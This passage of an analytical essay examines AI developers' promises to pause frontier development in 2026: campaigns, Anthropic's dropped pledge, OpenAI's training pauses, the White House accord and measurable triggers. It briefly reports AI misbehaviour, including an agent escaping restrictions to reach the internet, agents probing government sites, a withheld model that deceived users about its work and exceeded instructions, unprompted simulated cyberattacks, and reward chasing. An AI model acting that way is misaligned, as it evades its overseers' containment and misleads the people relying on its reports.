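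Critics have also used Anthropic's writings in this way. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's essay "Core Views on AI Safety" committed the company to "sound the alarm" or push for pauses if the evidence suggested that AI would be very hard to control. The post complains that Anthropic's leaders have instead sounded optimistic, and that the company never explained how it would decide to stop. The complaint about stopping still has force, but the one about optimism is out of date. By September 2026, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their own models were dangerous and needed regulation, as Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported.

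### Hunger strikes and marches for a new promise

Other campaigners have asked for a promise that no company had yet made. Some came from Stop AI, which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started in 2024 after they were expelled from PauseAI for favouring civil disobedience. In September 2025, Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. That month, Michael Trazzi also went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to agree to stop if the other leading developers did too.

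Trazzi then made a similar demand through street protests, in a campaign called Stop the AI Race. The campaign calls on the chief executive of every major AI developer to "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major developer in the world "credibly does the same". (Frontier models are the most advanced ones.) Under this condition, no company would have to pause alone.

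The first march, on 21 March 2026, went from Anthropic's headquarters to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and xAI. In the local television report *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, Campbell (2026) put the crowd at "dozens". The second march, on 11 July, went from OpenAI's office in Mission Bay to Anthropic's headquarters. The novelist Robin Sloan, who took part, put that crowd in the "low hundreds". The campaign may have grown between the marches, but a reporter and a sympathetic marcher could easily count the same crowd differently.

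In his *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), Sloan wrote that he would not have joined a general protest against AI. He was impressed that this campaign had an actual objective that the companies could conceivably meet. The demand for a joint pause also answers Anthropic's main reason for dropping its unilateral pause in February 2026, because careless developers can't set the pace if everyone stops together.

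Even if every chief executive signed, the pledge alone would not start a pause. Each would have promised to pause if all the others did, so they would all be keeping their promises if nobody paused. Somebody would still have to set a date. Trazzi seems to regard the pledge as a first step, since he told Campbell that once everyone had agreed to it, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI".

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* proposes a pledge for AI companies' employees. Each employee would promise to stop, for at least K months, work that advances AI if at least N employees at every frontier developer signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests first asking employees which version, if any, they would accept. Signatures can be counted, so everyone would know when the promise took effect. But a company could replace employees who stopped work, whereas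 a chief executive can stop the whole project.

In April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, though he had posted in both groups' online forums. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed the two groups for years, told Goldman that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Stop AI, which took part in the March demonstration, says it removed both its founders in 2025.

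### What the companies offered in June 2026

Between the two marches, Anthropic and OpenAI each published something close to what the campaigners wanted. In early June the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It promised to help build systems that would let developers check that others had stopped. If such systems existed, it added, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

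Days later, OpenAI suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) points out that OpenAI had been proposing something similar since 2023. OpenAI's version would leave the decision to governments, so it was less of a promise than Anthropic's.

| | Stop the AI Race's demand | Anthropic's June 2026 post | Proposed employees' pledge |
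|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Every major developer | Anthropic | Individual employees |
| What they do | Pause frontier development | "Slow down or temporarily pause" | Stop work that advances AI for at least K months |
| Condition | Every other major developer credibly pauses | Checking systems exist, and other leading developers verifiably slow down or pause | At least N employees at each frontier developer sign |
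| Strength | A public commitment | An expectation | A personal pledge |

Sloan thought Anthropic's post expressed "the spirit" of the marchers' demand, despite a few extra clauses. But Anthropic wrote only that it "expects" to slow down, and it could satisfy the wording by slowing a little. Its expectation also depends on verification systems that nobody has built. According to The Star, few people think developers could meet Anthropic's condition soon.

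Campaigners still found the post useful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt, welcomed it in *Announcing* (2026) as support for the option to pause and noted its strong media coverage. A developer that has called the option good for the world will find it harder to dismiss the option's advocates as extremists. However, there is no good evidence that the March demonstration prompted either post.

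The companies' employees soon joined in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in late July that more than 1,200 of them had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Altman said that week that he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown. Some chief executives also signed, to which Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists two other common objections, that China would not wait and that big developers want rules that keep smaller competitors out.

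Sinofsky had a point, because a company can stop some of its work without waiting for anyone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development that summer after the Hugging Face attack. But a company gives up far less by pausing some work after an accident than by halting indefinitely while competitors carry on.

### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

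Campaigners took up Anthropic's broken promise when the company went public. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers write that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that it warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

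*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' three main reasons. They said that Anthropic describes self-improving AI as a danger in public but as a competitive advantage to investors, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* identifies these bills as proposals in California and New York.

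The first charge has good support in Anthropic's own documents. Mint reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The second charge is right in substance, but "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic explained the February change at length. The word better describes how Anthropic dropped a different promise in March 2025.

About 80 people signed at first, and there were more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, and Lawrence Lessig, who had filed the former OpenAI employees' request in Musk's case. Meindertsma, Elmore and the heads of MIRI and ControlAI, another group that campaigns against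 superintelligence, also signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

That breadth probably explains why the statement contains no demand for a pause or a law. Elmore and Verdon could agree that Anthropic was claiming too much credit for safety, but they could hardly have agreed on what it should do instead. The signers ask readers only to "reject" Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, went a little further in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), urging people to think twice before investing.

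The charges still support the case for regulation, because a company that drops its own pledge while lobbying against public rules leaves fewer restraints on itself. Two months earlier, in September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Sanders based his case on developers' own admissions of danger rather than on a particular broken promise.

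Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. A spokesperson had already said in September that the company's safeguards were among the strongest in the industry and that it was the first developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also replied in October to similar criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode, the policy group that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made, including its support for SB 53, a delay to its Mythos model, strict filters on biology questions, and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little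 choice in several cases. The list is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic's concern for safety is fake, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about the pause, since none of these steps commits Anthropic to stopping if it can't control the risk.

A week after the statement, Amodei published an essay responding to an Axios story about how much power Anthropic's staff would give to AI. He wrote that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, partly to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). He made no new promise to pause.

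### Is a conditional promise too cheap?

Promising to pause if everyone else does commits a company to almost nothing if nobody expects the others to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI could both sign Stop the AI Race's pledge, be praised for it, and rely on another company to refuse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems likely to refuse, since he has said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". The demand covers every major developer in the world, which answers the objection that China would race ahead but also lets a single Chinese or American company prevent the pause.

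Whether an easily made promise is useful depends on what the developers want. Suppose each of two developers scores an outcome at 3 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses while the other races. If racing while the other pauses is worth 4, each will race whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison Axios used in July. A chief executive who saw the race this way could not honestly sign the promise.

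Now suppose that racing while the other pauses is worth only 2, perhaps because the chief executive is afraid of what the company would build. Each developer would then prefer to pause if its rival paused, but would still race if it expected the rival to race. If the chance that the rival pauses is q, pausing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 1 + q, so pausing is better only when q is above 50%. A public pledge could therefore change the outcome by making each developer more confident that the other will pause.

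That gets harder with more developers. With four rivals, any one of whom could spoil the pause by refusing, the chance that all four pause has to exceed 50%. If they decide independently, each would need to be about 84% likely to pause.

If a company signed a promise to stop provided all its rivals stopped too, campaigners would learn little about what it would actually do. They would learn more from a refusal. Developers often say they can't slow down because of their rivals, and one that refused to make this promise could no longer use that excuse. This is the best argument for the marchers' demand, and it holds even if the pause never happens.

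### Does punishing broken promises discourage new ones?

The campaign against Anthropic could lead other developers to promise less. Anthropic made one of the strictest pause commitments of any large developer, and after it dropped the commitment, a statement objecting to the decision drew more than 1,000 signatures. A company that had never promised to pause could not have faced that complaint. Anthropic also faces pressure from people who think it worries too much about safety. In October, it warned investors that its views could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

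Campaigners can reasonably reply that Anthropic's promises helped it recruit staff and win trust, and that a company that keeps those benefits after dropping the promise has benefited from something it did not deliver. If companies could break promises without consequences, outsiders would have no reason to believe new ones. Developers were also retreating from their pledges before the November statement. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), published in July, Tegmark pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all trying to work with the military, although companies had once broadly prohibited such work. Competition and government contracts are more likely causes of that retreat than fear of petitions.

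The risk is greater when critics treat an open revision like a secret one. If they call Anthropic's February rewrite "quiet", the next developer has less reason to explain its own changes. Campaigners could reduce the risk by giving credit for disclosure while criticising the substance of a change just as hard.

### The campaigners who want a ban

Some campaigners think asking companies for promises is a mistake. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support. The letter had more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, when the Center for AI Safety reported on it.

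Unlike a conditional promise, a ban would cover companies that refused to sign, and a chief executive could not revise it when competition got tougher. Supporters of a moratorium have complained since 2023 that developers use voluntary policies against them by presenting these as the sensible middle ground between a halt and doing nothing. Anthropic's scaling policy was their main example, and their case is stronger now that the policy has dropped the promise to pause that made it look like a serious alternative.

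A ban is difficult to achieve because it needs governments to act. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", according to the Associated Press, and one country's law would not stop developers elsewhere. A chief executive, by contrast, could sign a pledge immediately. Campaigners for a pledge can also argue that it would make a ban easier to pass, because companies that had publicly agreed to stop together would find it awkward to lobby against a law requiring them to do so.

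Companies could gain a lot from a conditional pledge if legislators accepted it as a substitute for regulation, since they might never have to keep it. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of slowing down for existential risk draws attention away from present harms such as military AI. The agency also reported that experts saw the companies as trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Campaigners can guard against a pledge replacing regulation by asking for both.

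## Have these promises changed what developers do?

Developers have kept many of their voluntary commitments, but it is hard to show that the commitments changed their behavior. The best test so far came in the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI paused training twice and then withheld a new model. OpenAI attributed these decisions to accidents, test results and its own safety rules, and is not known to have cited the Charter for any of them.

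### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed a year later. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers before release, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on what their models could do.

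*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. It turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company, using only what that company had published. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest (13%).

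The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which does not match the individual scores. The companies scored highest on labelling AI-made images and sound, at 92%, but half of them made no models that generate images or sound and mostly got the points by default.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no published evidence, and most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish any. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting abuse material.

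The vague wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. Two researchers first scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers. They would have agreed on about 50% if they had guessed at random, answering yes about as often as in the final scores.

The study also can't show that the commitments changed companies' behavior. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell them. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case signing early did little to make those companies more careful.

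The July 2026 accident happened because OpenAI failed to contain models it was still testing. OpenAI's top score did not predict this because the commitments dealt mostly with released models and stolen weights.

### OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face incident |
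| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold | The incident, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks |
| 20 September | Stopped a training run | An agent had got round restrictions and reached the live internet |
| 25 September | Extended the pause to other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | To check that it had closed the gap, and to test the system further |
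| 28 September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on staying within instructions and telling users what it had done |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models the company meant to release. Smaller training runs continued. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes new monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the monitored activity if they cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, so the company was accepting a real burden.

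However, the pause did little to delay OpenAI's next products. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported Altman as saying that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. Yicai also reported that online commenters suspected laboratories might start using safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outside evaluators investigated the Hugging Face incident, so the accident is not in doubt, but the public has mostly had to rely on OpenAI's account of what it paused.

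The September pause was broader. The headline of the *Los Angeles Times*' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) presents it as a response to that probing, but IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes a company report that links it to the agent that reached the internet on 20 September. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the company told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

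OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had reportedly planned to release in October. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), summarising *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, although better at completing difficult tasks without help. But the next day OpenAI released an upgrade of a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and new "always-on" agents called Dots, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026).

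### The calls for pacing

Between the two pauses, the leaders of the main American developers began to argue for slower progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that developers could not keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, but Mink points out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki did not say what should trigger a pause or how long it should last.

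In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which persuaded him that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

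Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. It did not promise to halt anything, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

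Altman quickly agreed that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In a longer statement on 14 September, which The Free Press Journal reported, he said, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." But he accepted that OpenAI would move more slowly than it could, and said developers should start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Nine days later he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

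These statements are weaker than the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, because neither chief executive named a condition that would require his company to stop. The promise to admit evaluators is more concrete, and an outsider can easily check whether the evaluators have arrived.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Amodei, Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the chief executives of Google and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Their companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make an independent committee of the board responsible for the arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the document is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's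 chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

The signatories did not agree to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A few days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The promise of an outside auditor could improve on the 2023 commitments, which gave nobody the job of checking compliance. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor. The auditors report to the company's board committee, and the published accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish their findings. Anyone repeating Wang and colleagues' study could run into the same lack of evidence.

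The accord also added little to what some companies were already doing. OpenAI had a board committee on safety, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised two weeks before the meeting to admit outside evaluators. The accord may matter more for Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

### What caused the slowdown?

| Possible cause | August pause | September pause | Withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Charter | Not cited | No sign | No sign |
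| Safety rules | Cited, for Astra | Cited: an assumption in a safety document had failed | Cited: the model missed OpenAI's standard for release |
| Accidents | Cited first | Cited | Not cited, though they had made the company more cautious |
| Officials | Not cited | A senator's deadline passed the day before | White House meeting the next day |
| Public and staff pressure | Employees' petition in July | Resignations and warnings in September | OpenAI's researchers raised concerns |

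Accidents best explain the two training pauses. OpenAI restricted its models immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before it decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The September pause began with the run in which an agent had escaped.

Anthropic has not promised to assist a rival, and in February it had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. Yet after incidents of its own, it built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's, as Fortune (2026) reported. Since the two companies made different promises but responded similarly to similar accidents, the accidents probably explain their responses better than the promises do.

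OpenAI's safety rules still seem to have affected how it responded. Once it decided that Astra might be at the Critical threshold, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company's rules required stronger safeguards before work on Astra could resume. The rules therefore probably prolonged the August slowdown, though not by much, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after 7 August.

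The clearest example of a rule at work comes from September. On the 14th, Altman said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a documented argument that a training run is safe, before its most important runs. Six days later, OpenAI found that a model had reached the live internet, although the safety case for its run was based on the assumption that it could not. The assumption was unambiguously wrong. OpenAI might well have stopped the run anyway, but having the assumption in writing made it harder to justify continuing.

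Officials probably had more influence on what OpenAI disclosed than on what it paused. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, with answers due by the 24th. OpenAI disclosed a group of incidents on the 25th. That day Altman admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in reporting them, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). The timing suggests that the request influenced the disclosure, but the senator could not order OpenAI to stop training. California's lawsuit can't have caused any of these steps, because the state filed it seven weeks after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

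Public pressure is a better explanation for the calls for pacing than for the pauses. The marches, the employees' petition and the September resignations all came before Altman's longer statement, but the first restrictions came immediately after the accident that prompted the petition.

The withheld model is the hardest case to explain. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misleads users about its work is also a bad product, and a company with no principles might have held it back too. OpenAI was also facing bad publicity. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI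 cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), on the day of the announcement OpenAI apologised to Australia over its agents' access to government websites, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the existing Astra model carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations more often than earlier models.

Commercial motives may have played a part throughout. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training could free some computing power for customers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) mentions a cynical reading of Amodei's essay as marketing for the sale. But OpenAI's investors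 were already disappointed with its growth in August, so that was a bad time to announce a delay for show.

### Did OpenAI invoke the Charter?

OpenAI's August post repeats the mission sentence but does not mention the Charter, and the company is not known to have cited the Charter in September. Altman came closest to citing an earlier promise in August, when he wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety (The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). He did not say where OpenAI had promised this, but the most likely source is the Preparedness Framework, because the Charter contains no such commitment.

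OpenAI slowed down because it could not control its own models, which its Charter does not require. The Charter's stop-and-assist clause commits OpenAI to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and to start helping it. When OpenAI slowed down, it did not stop competing with anyone or offer a rival its staff or computing power. Apart from the merger talks during the 2023 board crisis, it is not known to have come close to doing what the clause describes.

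The slowdown is therefore little evidence of whether OpenAI would keep that promise. But it weakens one excuse for breaking it, because OpenAI managed to hold back its largest planned training run while its competitors carried on.

### Do charters work less visibly?

Published principles might still affect companies through hiring. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* claims that this happens (Amodei, 2026). Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

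This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate the practice's importance. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while also encouraging them to be careful.

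The promise to admit evaluators offers some support for Amodei's broader claim that good practices spread. Anthropic made the promise, and OpenAI matched it within days. Six companies then agreed to use outside auditors, but the accord did not specify that auditors would have the same access as employees. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. One company's commitment seems to have changed what another was willing to promise, though publicity may explain this better than recruitment.

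OpenAI's Charter clearly helped it hire people who cared about safety. Some of them later opposed the company's restructuring, and researchers' concerns led to the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark were among 22 scientists and other experts who called on policymakers to put auditors inside AI companies. The Charter deserves some credit for what employees who pushed for caution achieved if it attracted them to OpenAI, but nobody has shown that the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra joined because of the Charter or would have kept quiet without it.

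The effect on regulators is easier to trace, because the 2025 agreements and SB 53 let officials act on statements that had been voluntary. But neither California nor Delaware is yet known to have used the Charter to change how OpenAI trains or releases a model.

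## What would make such a promise hold under competitive pressure?

A promise is likely to hold under competitive pressure if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it, or if someone else can enforce it. Economists call this a credible commitment. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause is weak on both counts. OpenAI decides for itself whether the clause applies. The 2025 memorandum obliges it to publish the Charter, but if it never acted on the clause, it would mostly risk embarrassment.

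### What breaking the promise has to cost

Suppose a careful rival is close to AGI, and a company that promised to stop competing has to decide whether to keep its promise. Continuing to compete is worth 10 to the people deciding. Stopping is worth 4, since they would still be glad to see AGI go well if the rival built it. They will keep competing unless they would lose more than 6 by breaking the promise.

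| Arrangement | Value of keeping the promise | Value of breaking or deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| The only cost is embarrassment, worth 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Penalty of 20, with a 25% chance that anyone proves the breach | 4 | 5 |
| Penalty of 20, with a 40% chance of proof | 4 | 2 |
| Penalty of 20, with a 40% chance of proof, but the company can delete the promise first at a cost of 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Penalty of 20, with a 25% chance of proof, and the rival gives the company a stake worth 3 | 7 | 5 |

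A clear trigger helps because it makes a breach easier to prove. But even a heavy penalty for a breach won't help if the company can withdraw the promise beforehand with little consequence. Receiving a share of the rival's gains also helps, because the company then gives up less by stopping.

Penalties would have to be very large to work alone. Suppose the company had to give some of its shares to a charity if it broke the promise, and enforcement was certain. If the company would be worth 10 if it carried on and 4 if it stopped, the owners would still prefer to carry on unless they lost more than 60% of the shares. Few investors would agree to that in advance. Giving somebody the power to stop the company is therefore more realistic than penalizing it afterwards.

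How much a company loses by holding back also depends on whether its competitors do the same. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow American companies' work. It concludes that limits on American developers' computing power or methods would use up part of their lead but probably not all of it. That weakens the argument that China makes restraint impossible, but it is less reassuring for a company that stops alone, because its American competitors would carry on.

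### Why internal safeguards give way to profit

A company can try to avoid the problem by giving power to directors who care more about the mission than about money. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained why this tends to fail in companies with many small shareholders. A bidder offers to buy the company and raise profits by dropping its social commitments. Each shareholder knows that their own choice won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan sell. Directors who fear such a bid abandon the commitments before one is made. Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift".

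*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but overlooked a greater threat from employees and the technology companies that supply their computing power. Both companies gave large stakes to these "superstakeholders," who want profit as much as any investor does and can cripple the company by leaving. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to fire Altman, but it reinstated him within days, after employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Early the next year, employees sold shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before.

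The chapter presents its account of employees' motives as speculation. Employees may have thought that the board was wrong, and in 2026 researchers' concerns helped to persuade OpenAI to withhold a model. Still, the episode shows that a board can do little with its formal powers if the people it depends on refuse to cooperate. Stopping work to help Anthropic would demand far more of OpenAI's staff than accepting a new chief executive would have.

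One remedy is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over, say, three years. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over pay, so the chapter recommends an outside referee over the company's own board. It also raises the concern that some dangers might appear decades after the shares had been paid out. That objection is weaker now that many forecasters expect the critical period within a few years.

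Another remedy is for a company to borrow cheaply on the condition that the debt turns into shares if it abandons its mission, which would dilute the existing owners. It could use the borrowed money to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. But few investors want to buy such debt, and somebody would still have to judge whether the company had abandoned its mission.

### A measurable trigger

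A measurable trigger makes it harder for a company to deny that its promise applies. But the number may measure the wrong thing, or companies may learn to manipulate it. OpenAI and Anthropic argued over this problem in late 2026, though in relation to limits on their own models, not help for a rival.

In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called pretraining loss because it describes the model after the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a pretraining loss of about 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the correct next piece a probability of about 37% on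 average, and a loss of 0.69 would mean 50%.

Pachocki argued that new abilities appear as this number falls. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further surprises at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

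Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November and suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that OpenAI admitted interpreting shared standards would require "some degree of judgment". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

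Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, with capability scores from an index Anthropic uses internally.

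| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that a target is easier to manipulate once companies have a reason to, and that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed reinforcement learning can teach models to chase rewards instead of doing what people want.

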